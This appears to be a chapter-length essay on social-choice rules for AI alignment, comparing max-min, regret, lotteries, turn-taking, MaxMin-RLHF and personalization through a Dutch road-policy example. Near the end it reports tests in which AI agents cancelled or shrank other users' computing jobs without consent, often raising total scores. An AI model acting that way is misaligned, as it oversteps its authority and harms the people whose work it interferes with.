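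A different weakness of the Nash product is that it makes sense only when every class gains. *Settling the Score* (2023), a study of rules for dividing a shared resource, leaves out the Nash product because the study measures how much people lose.

### Policies 7, 11 and 12 from four zero points

Each of the three Dutch policies leaves some class worse off than under the status quo. The middle-sized class loses 2.875 under policy 7, the largest class loses 0.735 under policy 11, and the middle-sized class loses 0.835 under policy 12. Max-min therefore selects policy 11, by a margin of 0.1.

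That margin is too small to rely on. Treating the errors in the published coefficients as independent gives a standard error of about 0.3 for the largest class's loss and 0.5 for the middle-sized class's. If the agent may also leave things as they are, the status quo scores zero for everyone and beats all three policies. Max-min measured from the status quo gives every class a veto over any change that would harm it.

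The choice also depends on where the agent sets the zero point of the utility scale. The next table gives the lowest class score for each policy, newly calculated from the utilities that Martinho and colleagues published.

| Zero point for each class | Policy 7 | Policy 11 | Policy 12 | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | −2.88 | −0.74 | −0.84 | 11 |
| Its worst of all 16 policies | 1.54 | 5.41 | 4.25 | 11 |
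| Its worst of these three | 0 | 0 | 2.04 | 12 |
| Its best of these three | −5.12 | −3.18 | −1.95 | 12 |

The last row is min-max regret with the signs reversed, and it picks policy 12. With the status quo as the zero point, the Nash product can't rank the three policies because none of them benefits every class. With the second zero point, it picks policy 12, whether or not the agent weights classes by their shares.

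The status quo is a natural zero point for a government that needs consent to make changes. But if current arrangements are unfair, it is a poor choice, because a class that benefits from them can block reform.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the max-min rule into the training of language models. They began by proving what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Such a model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much of the data each group supplies. Its parameters must therefore differ from those that would suit a group with share s by at least

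ε(1 − s) / 4D

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the numbers that describe each response. With two groups of 80 and 20 percent, this minimum error is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum for the *alignment gap*, the difference between the score a group would give to a language model trained only for that group and the score it gives to the shared one. The minimum is higher for small and unusual groups.

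A group's alignment gap is its regret. When groups want incompatible things, no shared model can bring every group's regret to zero, so the result also counts against a model trained by max-min. The result supports the claim that pooling neglects minorities, but it doesn't show which rule should replace pooling.

Their own method has two stages. A version of expectation-maximization sorts annotators into groups, assigning each annotator wholly to one group, and fits a reward model to each. Training then repeats three steps:

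1. Estimate the average reward that each group's reward model gives to the language model's current responses.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 percent preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one kind of review could please both groups. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where protecting one group harms another.

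The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the proportions of two groups in the data and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
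|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

With a two-to-one majority, the reward model was already no better than guessing (50 percent) at predicting the minority's preferences. With a ten-to-one majority, it favoured the response the minority disliked in most comparisons.

They then trained language models for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of wins under the first group's preferences, then under the second's. The second group was the minority in the ten-to-one data.

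| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the models trained on ten-to-one data by 10 to 15 points for the minority group and lost nothing for the majority. But according to the set-up description, its own reward models learned from 60 users divided evenly between the two groups. A fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on even data, where the minority group's advantage shrinks to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With only 50 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about seven points. The minority group's results all favor MaxMin-RLHF, but they can't show how well the method protects a group that supplied a tenth of the data.

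The sorting placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds. However, GPT-4 was following fixed descriptions, and real annotators are unlikely to divide so cleanly.

### When the worst-off class is tiny or poorly measured

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1 to 20 percent. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20 percent of the data, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used. Giving a group priority does not help much if the agent has a poor estimate of what the group wants.

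Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn from everybody which features of a response people care about, and to use each group's own answers only to learn how much weight it gives them. In their analysis, the error in a group's reward model then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset rather than of the group's share. In experiments on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF. The method relies on groups having something in common, because if only the minority cares about a feature, the minority's few answers are still the only evidence about it.

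Better estimates do not solve the zero-point problem. Comparisons between responses determine a group's rewards only up to a constant, as Mukherjee and colleagues note. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but a different group might then have the lowest reward and receive all the training. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by assuming a particular formula for rewards, which sets the constants without evidence about which group is worse off.

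Min-max regret avoids this problem more cleanly because the constants cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) trains a separate language model for each hidden type of annotator, then combines them into one using min-max regret.

An agent can also collect better data about the people it understands least. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can collect human answers to only a fifth of the comparisons and has an AI system guess each person's answers to the rest. Their method estimates how accurately the training data represent each person, then requests the human answers that would help most, giving extra weight to people whom the data represent badly. In the setting they tested, correcting an error for someone with an accuracy score of 0.5 counted about 7.5 times as much as correcting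 an equal error for someone with a score of 0.9.

That setting also gave double weight to a chosen tenth of the population. It recovered 75 to 86 percent of the difference between training on AI guesses alone and training on correct answers alone. The training experiments used invented characters with synthetic preferences, so the result has not been tested on real disagreement. Still, using egalitarian priorities this way is easier to defend than max-min policy-making, because a developer can learn accurately what everyone wants before deciding whose wishes prevail.

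Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for users with different tastes and found that some users' reward models were much harder to optimize than others. Even with accurate reward models, a max-min agent might spend nearly all its training on a group whose reward is hard to optimize and barely improve that group's position.

A blunter safeguard is a size floor, which protects only classes above a certain share of the population. If the agent again chooses among the three Dutch policies, measured from the status quo, a floor of 20 percent would exclude the smallest class without changing the choice of policy 11. A floor of 25 percent would also exclude the middle-sized class and lead to policy 12. Any floor leaves the groups just below it unprotected, and these may include people with rare disabilities, who are among those the egalitarian most wants to protect.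 A minimum number of respondents would be easier to justify, because a planner can meet it by surveying more people from a small class.

### Splitting a class

Dividing a class into two identical halves leaves the max-min choice unchanged, but dividing it into parts that differ can change it. The class's utility is an average, so at least one part must have a utility at or below that average. An option's lowest score can therefore only fall or stay the same as classes are divided more finely.

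In the Dutch case, a slight difference within the largest class would be enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose a researcher splits that class into halves that lose 0.94 and 0.53 from policy 11, while both still gain from policy 12. The average loss is unchanged, but the worst-off class under policy 11 now fares worse than the worst-off class under policy 12, so the agent switches to policy 12. Martinho and colleagues settled on three classes partly for ease of interpretation, so a choice about presentation could decide a national road policy. If the researcher kept splitting until each resident was a class, the person with the most to lose would determine the agent's choice.

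Min-max regret is open to the same objection, since dividing classes more finely can raise the largest regret but never lower it. With the Nash product, splitting a class into two with identical preferences doesn't change the result if the agent weights classes by share. Without those weights, the split would double the class's influence.

A size floor prevents classes from being divided endlessly but creates a new opportunity for manipulation. With a floor of 5 percent, an analyst could remove protection from a class that makes up 8 percent of the population by splitting it into two classes of 4 percent.

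Another reply is to protect many groups at once, including overlapping ones, so that the protection relies less on any one way of dividing people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do this for language models that are given each user's group memberships. Their method compares each group's average utility with the most the group could get if all users received responses from the same fixed mix. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have received about 8 percent more utility from the best fixed mix for that group than it did from their method. Under a method that ignored groups, the corresponding figure was 28 percent.

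Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but small groups remain hard to serve. The main term in the error bound is ten times as large for a group with 1 percent of users as for the whole population. The guarantee also covers only averages over the listed groups, so an unlisted subgroup may still do badly. The method works by giving different users different responses, so a government choosing one car tax for everybody cannot use it.

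### What the majority gives up

Choosing policy 11 over policy 12 raises the lowest class score by 0.1, but it turns the largest class's gain of 2.45 into a loss of 0.74, a difference of 3.18 per member. The middle-sized class is better off by 1.95 per member, but it is only a third as large. The largest class also becomes the worst-off class, so the rule mostly changes which class loses.

Regret handles this better because it counts what the largest class gives up, but an option that would never be chosen can still change the result. Suppose a fourth policy would give the middle-sized class a gain of 2.5 and ruin the other two classes. Adding it raises the middle-sized class's regret under policy 12 from 1.95 to 3.34. This exceeds the largest regret under policy 11, so the agent switches to policy 11.

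Other rules lie between the weighted sum and max-min. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a family of them from earlier work by Park and colleagues, which scores an option by

(1/α) × ln(average of e^(αG))

where G is a class's reward or gain. Values of α near 0 give the plain average, and the more negative α is, the more the worst-off class counts. Applied to the Dutch gains over the status quo with every class counting equally, the rule switches from policy 12 to policy 11 when α reaches about −1. If the average is weighted by class share, the switch comes only at about −11, because the class that loses from policy 11 is three times as large as the class that loses from policy 12. A planner who wants some protection for the worst off but also thinks that numbers matter would have to be very averse to low scores before choosing policy 11.

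During training, Srewa and colleagues' method keeps a running average of each group's past rewards and gives more weight to groups that are behind. If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the second gets 88 percent of the weight. Once rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average. In tests on survey questions with three small language models, it improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28 percent over plain averaging, and in most cases it had a higher overall average than max-min. Each country or demographic group counted once in these tests, however many people it contained.

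*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) includes a rule that counts the people in each class and explicitly limits the sacrifice. The agent ignores a class's lead over the worst-off class up to a threshold, then counts any lead beyond it in full, multiplied by the size of the class. A threshold of zero gives the weighted sum, and a very high one gives max-min. In the Dutch case, the agent chooses policy 12 unless the threshold exceeds about 3.2. By the three-class estimates, a lead of that size is worth roughly €1,000 a year in car tax to a member of the largest class.

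## The case for giving each class its share of decisions

Under the rules described so far, an agent that faces the same choice again makes the same decision. If the Dutch agent chose among policies 7, 11 and 12 every year, the weighted sum would always select policy 12, and the middle-sized class, which prefers the status quo to policy 12, would always lose. Max-min, with utilities measured from the status quo, would always select policy 11, and the largest class would lose instead.

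Supporters of proportionality object to the same class winning every dispute. They think a class with 20 percent of the people should get its way in about 20 percent of disputed decisions. Its members would have votes but no influence if it never won, and a fifth of the population would rule the rest if it always did. An agent can give each class its share by drawing lots or by having the classes take turns.

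### Drawing a ballot

The random ballot adopts the favourite option of one person drawn at random. In the Dutch case, the largest and smallest classes both put policy 12 first, and the middle-sized class puts policy 11 first. Policy 12 therefore has about a 78 percent chance of being chosen, and policy 11 about 22 percent. Policy 7 is nobody's favourite, so it never wins.

Compared with adopting policy 12 every time, the draw cuts the middle-sized class's average loss from 0.84 to 0.41. It also lowers the largest class's average gain from 2.45 to 1.75 and the weighted sum from 1.92 to 1.55.

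Nobody can gain by lying. A resident's answer matters only if the draw picks her, and then the agent adopts whatever she named, so she should name her real favourite. Under the Borda count, residents can sometimes gain by lying. Economists call the random ballot *random dictatorship*. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) states that a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that only random dictatorships both give nobody a reason to lie and never choose an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

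The protection against exaggeration weakens if the agent draws an estimated class instead of a person. Each resident's survey answers then affect the estimated class shares and utilities, so residents may gain by exaggerating. To encourage honest answers, the agent should draw individuals and do what each one asked for.

The random ballot also needs data that AI developers often discard. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can reproduce it from pooled pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C are the favourites of 60, 30 and 10 percent of annotators, but the same pairwise percentages could come from a population where those shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent. Kim and colleagues instead work out which sets of first-choice shares fit the comparisons and choose probabilities close to them.

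### Maximal lotteries

Choosing options by lottery doesn't guarantee each class a proportional share of decisions. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery beats it. If the agent draws one option from the maximal lottery and a second from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second.

When one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. In a two-way choice, a class with 51 percent of the people therefore wins every time. Policy 12 beats both rivals, so the middle-sized Dutch class would never get policy 11.

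The rule uses chance only when majority preferences form a circle. In the earlier example, 40 percent of residents put the motorway first, 35 percent the junctions and 25 percent resurfacing. A random ballot would use those percentages as the probabilities. The maximal lottery gives the motorway 50 percent, the junctions 20 percent and resurfacing 30 percent. The junctions get the lowest probability because they lose to the motorway by 30 points and beat only resurfacing, which has a modest chance of being drawn.

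Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are also the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is that if two electorates separately accept the same lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too. The second is that adding near-copies of an option must not change the chances of the other options, and the near-copies must divide their combined chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options. These conditions limit an official's power to manipulate the outcome by dividing the electorate or padding the list of options, but they don't protect a minority from losing every time. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to standard RLHF, is designed to produce a maximal lottery, so it shares this weakness.

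### Taking turns

An agent that makes a series of decisions can remove the luck by keeping a record of who has won. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies rules that use such a record to identify voters dissatisfied with past decisions. One of these rules, *Sequential Phragmén*, adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in the 1890s.

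Each person starts with a *load* of zero, and each decision adds one unit of load, shared among people who support the chosen option. For every decision, the agent takes these steps:

1. Ask everyone which options they approve.
2. For each option, work out how high its supporters' loads would rise if they shared one more unit. The new load goes to the supporters with the least, like water filling the lowest part of a basin.
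3. Choose the option with the lowest resulting level.
4. Update the loads and move on to the next decision.

Suppose a population of ten has classes of six, three and one, and each class always wants a different option. A win raises each member's load by 1/6 in the largest class, 1/3 in the middle one and 1 in the smallest. The table shows the load that each class's members would have if their option won. The larger class wins ties.

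| Decision | 60% class | 30% class | 10% class | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 7 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 9 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 10% |

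The classes win six, three and one of the ten decisions. A random ballot would produce the same numbers on average, but the smallest class would have a 35 percent chance of winning nothing.

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) proved a guarantee for groups that agree only some of the time. If 30 percent of voters share an approved option in ten of twenty decisions, at least one of them must approve the outcome in at least three of the twenty. The guarantee covers every group of voters, and nobody has to define the groups beforehand. An analyst therefore can't change the result by splitting a class in two, as long as the agent records each person's approvals, which is an advantage over max-min.

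However, the guarantee does not ensure that smaller classes win any disputes, because it also counts decisions on which everyone agrees. In the example, after the largest class's first win, one unanimous decision would bring every class's load to 0.2 and erase the smaller classes' credit. If a unanimous decision followed every dispute, the largest class would win all the disputes. An agent meant to share out disputed decisions should therefore leave unanimous ones out when it calculates loads.

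Classes can also gain by lying under turn-taking rules. A class can hide its support for an option that will win anyway, so that the win doesn't count toward its share and it has a stronger claim on the next decision. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule of this kind can eliminate gains from misreporting.

### Tests of turn-taking

Chandak and colleagues compared proportional rules with choosing the most widely approved option each time. In simulations with a one-third minority, choosing the most approved option often left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost no decisions they approved of. Under the proportional rules, that quarter approved of far more decisions, but average satisfaction was lower.

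The researchers also used ballots from elections in California and Colorado, where voters decided many offices and local measures at once. One rule, *Proportional Approval Voting*, spread satisfaction more evenly than the actual voting method, with almost no loss in average satisfaction. It counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then picks the set of decisions with the highest total. The rule requires knowing all the decisions in advance, and an agent governing year by year wouldn't know them.

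In their last test, the researchers trained a separate model on the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 new dilemmas. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as the most-approved rule in 84 percent of dilemmas, so pooling the data had not blended the countries' views in proportion. The five proportional rules in the test produced more equal results. But they had picked alternatives on which the countries disagreed strongly, because the countries mostly agreed on random ones. Each country also had one vote whatever its population, so the test provides little evidence about classes of unequal size.

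Proportionality reduces total satisfaction. In the ten-decision example, always following the largest class satisfies 60 percent of people on average, while taking turns satisfies 46 percent. Teh (2026) proved in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* that in the worst cases the loss can grow with the number of decisions. A weaker guarantee, that every sufficiently large and united group gets at least one decision it approves, causes almost no loss once decisions far outnumber voters.

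### A lottery inside a single model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such rules for AI systems. It describes a system by its *impact*, which is how much of each feature the system's choices deliver compared with deciding every case between two options by coin toss.

In the earlier choice between two roads, the faster road saves 20 minutes but causes ten more injuries a year than the safer one. The journey-time class has 70 percent of residents and the safety class has 30 percent. A random ballot picks the faster road 70 percent of the time, 20 points more often than a coin toss would. The ballot's impact is therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes saved and 0.2 × 10 = 2 more injuries a year. With the coefficients given earlier, the journey-time class gains 0.1 × 4 − 0.06 × 2 = 0.28, and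 the safety class loses 0.28. Under majority rule, the gain and the loss would both be 0.70.

If utility is a weighted sum of the features, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to show that a developer can build a random ballot into one model. The model gives each answer with a suitable probability instead of drawing a person for every question. Everyone's expected welfare is then the same as under the draw, or as close to it as the developer likes.

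Random dictatorship has been called a "focal example" of a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie, but it isn't the only one. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences at all. When utilities are weighted sums of features, more rules remove the incentive to lie, including a separate majority vote on each two-way question. Honesty is therefore no reason to prefer random dictatorship to majority rule on such questions, and supporters of random dictatorship have to rely on fairness.

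In the same analysis, standard RLHF can come close to a random ballot. If annotators answer consistently and all label the same mix of questions, the trained model has the same impact as drawing an annotator at random for each question. This applies to a model that gives responses in the proportions its reward scores predict (β = 1 in the earlier calculation), not to one trained to favour high scores more strongly.

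### Intensity and importance

A random ballot doesn't account for how much people care. In the first road example, it would pick the motorway two thirds of the time and produce an average utility of 4, while rebuilding the junctions would produce 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the share of achievable welfare a random ballot loses can be arbitrarily close to all of it. The worst cases occur when a small group cares intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

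They found only limited losses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and the Moral Machine dilemmas. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in which option they favoured. That is reassuring for similar problems, but a policy that threatens a few people's homes is closer to the worst case. For such policies, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another rule that maximizes the weighted sum while keeping everyone's welfare above a chosen floor.

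A related problem with turn-taking is that a class's turn may fall on a minor decision. In the example, the 10 percent class wins the tenth decision, which might be about the colour of road signs, while the third might be about a hospital. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending their model to weight decisions by importance. An agent could, for instance, assign three units of load to a decision that is three times as important. But classes will disagree about importance and have a reason to exaggerate it. Whoever sets the order of decisions can also influence which class wins each one.

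### Grave decisions

Drawing lots between policies 11 and 12 would let chance decide whether the Netherlands has 100 more serious injuries a year or 100 fewer. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) proved that averaging preferences gives a minority less than its share of disputed cases. They mention the random ballot as an alternative with serious shortcomings, and note that Gibbard himself called such methods "unattractive".

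Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They think chance is easier to accept when a group decides often, because luck then evens out. They also point out that the probabilities can serve as shares of time or money. The Dutch agent could adopt policy 12 in seven years out of nine and policy 11 in the other two, without a draw. This works only for decisions that recur and that the agent can reverse. For a single decision that can't be divided or undone, the only proportional option is a lottery, and there is a stronger case for the other rules.

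### Consistency over time

Families and firms can't plan around a road policy that changes with each class's turn, and money spent on one plan may be wasted under the next. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed scoring formula can also give each class its share, if the agent applies it to many different cases.

The weights that a class gives to an option's features can be represented as an arrow. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, two classes agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of comparisons, where θ is the angle in degrees between their arrows. The *angular mean* is the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to the classes' arrows, weighted by class share. For two classes of 60 and 40 percent with exactly opposite wishes, it lies 72 degrees from the larger class's arrow and 108 from the smaller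 one's. Decisions based on it match the larger class's preference 60 percent of the time and the smaller one's 40 percent. Decisions based on the ordinary weighted average would match the larger class's preference every time.

Baharav and colleagues proved that the angular mean matches each class's preferences on at least a fraction of comparisons equal to that class's share. In the example of exact opposites, though, the formula does this by giving most of its weight to considerations that neither class cares about, so the details of each case decide which class gets its way almost at random. Comparisons that nobody disputes also count toward the guarantee, so a class that agrees with the others on most things could receive its full share and still lose every dispute.

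In tests on preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and the Moral Machine dilemmas, people's weights were so similar that every rule easily met the proportionality standard. The researchers then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-served person 0.3 times the agreement that proportionality required, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times. The worst-served person did much better, at 76 times, under a rule that could adjust its weights within each batch of cases instead of keeping to one fixed formula.

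## The case against a single deciding agent

Under all the rules so far, one agent makes a single decision that applies to every class. Some critics reply that an agent can often give different people different things, so no class has to lose. Others deny that counting people's preferences, however carefully, gives an agent any right to decide.

### Giving different people different answers

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed that each person should have the final say on some matters, whatever everyone else prefers. Baum and Slavkovik apply this condition, which Sen called liberalism, to AI systems. Someone who objects to nudity may want her phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average view of all users instead, she would lose the final say on something that is her own business.

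Sen also proved that no rule can always respect both such personal rights and unanimous preferences. In a version of his example, Ann most wants nobody to watch a violent film, but would rather watch it herself than let Bob watch it. Bob most wants Ann to watch it, but would rather watch it himself than have nobody watch it. If each decides for themselves, Bob watches it and Ann doesn't, although both would prefer that Ann watch it instead of Bob. The conflict arises because each cares about what the other watches.

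Personal choice is easier to defend for the wording of chatbot answers, because people rarely care how a chatbot words its answers to strangers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, training on everyone's comparisons favours directness, and the 40 percent get worse answers with no benefit to the majority. A model that adapted to each user could serve both groups. As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and prediction tasks.

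In the same paper, Gârbacea concedes that a personalized model could manipulate its users, reveal their politics or health from harmless-looking preferences, and keep them comfortable in opinions they might otherwise have outgrown. Gârbacea thinks developers can manage these risks by letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

Learning every user's preferences separately takes a lot of data. Groupwise learning from human feedback, the method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings, needs only one comparison per person because it learns about groups. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder. Training separately for every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would create 1,024 problems, most of them with hardly any data. The method instead keeps one *lottery* for each group, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response:

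1. When a new person arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups she belongs to.
2. Draw one response from the mix, pick a different one at random, and ask her which she prefers.
3. In each of her groups, shift the lottery towards the response she chose. Give that group's lottery more weight in future mixes if it favoured her choice more strongly than the mix did.
4. After the last person, use the average of the mixes from all rounds.

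Brodkey and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for every named group at once. Given enough comparisons, no fixed lottery would beat the finished policy noticeably more often than it lost in head-to-head comparisons among the group's members. This limits each group's *distortion*, the average utility the group would get from its best fixed lottery divided by the average utility it gets from the policy. A distortion below 1 means the policy does better than that lottery. For example, if half the users like only response A and half like only response B, any fixed lottery satisfies half of them on average. A policy that gives everyone their favourite satisfies them all, so its distortion for the whole population is 0.5.

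The coffee test covered 3,369 people. Its six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. On this scale, the results already given for the worst-served group are 1.08 for the groupwise method and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same lottery. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, which would have closed most of that gap. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. Random choice did much worse in a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue. It scored 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the groupwise method.

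The method requires data on which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use, but membership in a latent class is hidden. An agent could estimate a person's class from her earlier choices, but the guarantee would then cover the people the agent places in the class, who may not be its true members. Group membership must also predict what people want. When it doesn't, no method can guarantee more than the best method that treats everyone alike, as Brodkey and colleagues proved.

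### When one decision binds everyone

Gârbacea limits personalization to behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone and level of detail, and says that behaviour affecting other people "must remain universal". Most public policy affects other people. A region can't build a motorway through a valley for one class and keep the valley quiet for another, and a safety rule that exempts people who dislike it doesn't protect anyone from those people. A tax can differ between people, but if the agent charged less to the class that most dislikes tax, residents would have good reason to answer the survey as if they belonged to that class.

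Some settings, such as a self-driving car that learns from its passengers, seem private but aren't. Seth Baum cites a finding that the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13 percent depending on how engineers programmed them.

Another option is to give each person an agent and let the agents negotiate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with AI agents that had to share a scarce resource. They compared a single coordinator serving every user with a setup in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

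| What the users shared | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| A queue for adding code before a software release | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

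As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply reran them.

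Other fixes worked even better. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had an extra lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they knew the release manager's priority order. Better instructions raised the clinic teams to 95 and 92 percent, higher than coordinators that had not received those instructions.

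These results count against leaving separate agents to coordinate on their own, but they don't show that one agent must make every decision. In the computing and release settings, the teams mostly lacked an agreed order of priority. Somebody has to supply one, so separate agents still need an aggregation rule. The scores in those two settings also added up the value of completed work, using values the researchers had assigned. That favours an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, and an egalitarian might score the same runs differently.

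Separate agents can also go wrong by reacting alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which 129 of the 240 human participants averaged less than an hour per journey, while none of the AI agents did. In one mixture of people and agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The agents made the same choice as one another, although each choice may have looked sensible on its own.

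In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, by an AI judge's count. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. But a researcher whose job was cancelled by a stranger's agent still has reason to complain, even if the total is higher.

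### What gives the agent a right to decide

A resident can make the same complaint about a coordinator that weighs everyone's preferences correctly. Seth Baum considers three reasons for basing an AI's ethics on society's views. The first is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the slogan "no taxation without representation". The others are that designers who would rather not think about ethics can leave it to the public, and that crowds are wise.

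He rejects the second reason because designers must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The argument that crowds are wise requires a standard for a good result, and that standard has to come from a moral view adopted in advance. The argument that people should have a say holds in a weaker form, because consulting the public reduces how far designers impose their own views, but the designers' views still shape those three decisions.

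The choices of whom to include, how to measure their preferences, and how to combine them can each change the outcome. Leaving out children under 15 excludes about a quarter of humanity, and people not yet born can't answer a survey. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. Their estimates ranged from −6 percent to infinity, so depending on the estimate used, an agent might conclude that the public values the future more than the present or doesn't value it at all. He also notes that a US presidential candidate can win the most votes and lose the election, because the electoral college groups voters by state. Similarly, the decisions of an agent that works by latent class can depend on how an analyst groups people.

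Robinson (2023) asks in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* what the agent should do when people disagree about right and wrong. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an agent that can't check should treat their beliefs as evidence. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and the agent should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement doesn't clearly fit either case, and researchers have proposed three kinds of solution.

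| Solution | What the agent does with people's moral views | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Largely ignores them and applies a theory or principles | Following human rights doctrine |
| Compromise | Looks for a fair settlement between them | Voting |
| Epistemic | Treats them as evidence of what is right | Maximizing expected choiceworthiness |

Robinson lists the Dutch road study as an epistemic solution, but an AI that weights preference classes by their share of the population is a compromise between them.

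Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest. Picking one contested theory is risky, and principles that everyone accepts leave many questions open. Neither of the other two types is clearly better at producing decisions that people can accept and predict. People may also disagree about the method, and consulting them about it would itself require a method, so the agent has to start with one. She proposes starting with the one that has the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a moral mistake is and how bad it would be. For especially sensitive decisions, such as when to launch nuclear missiles, she notes that people can reduce the risk by not using an AI at all.

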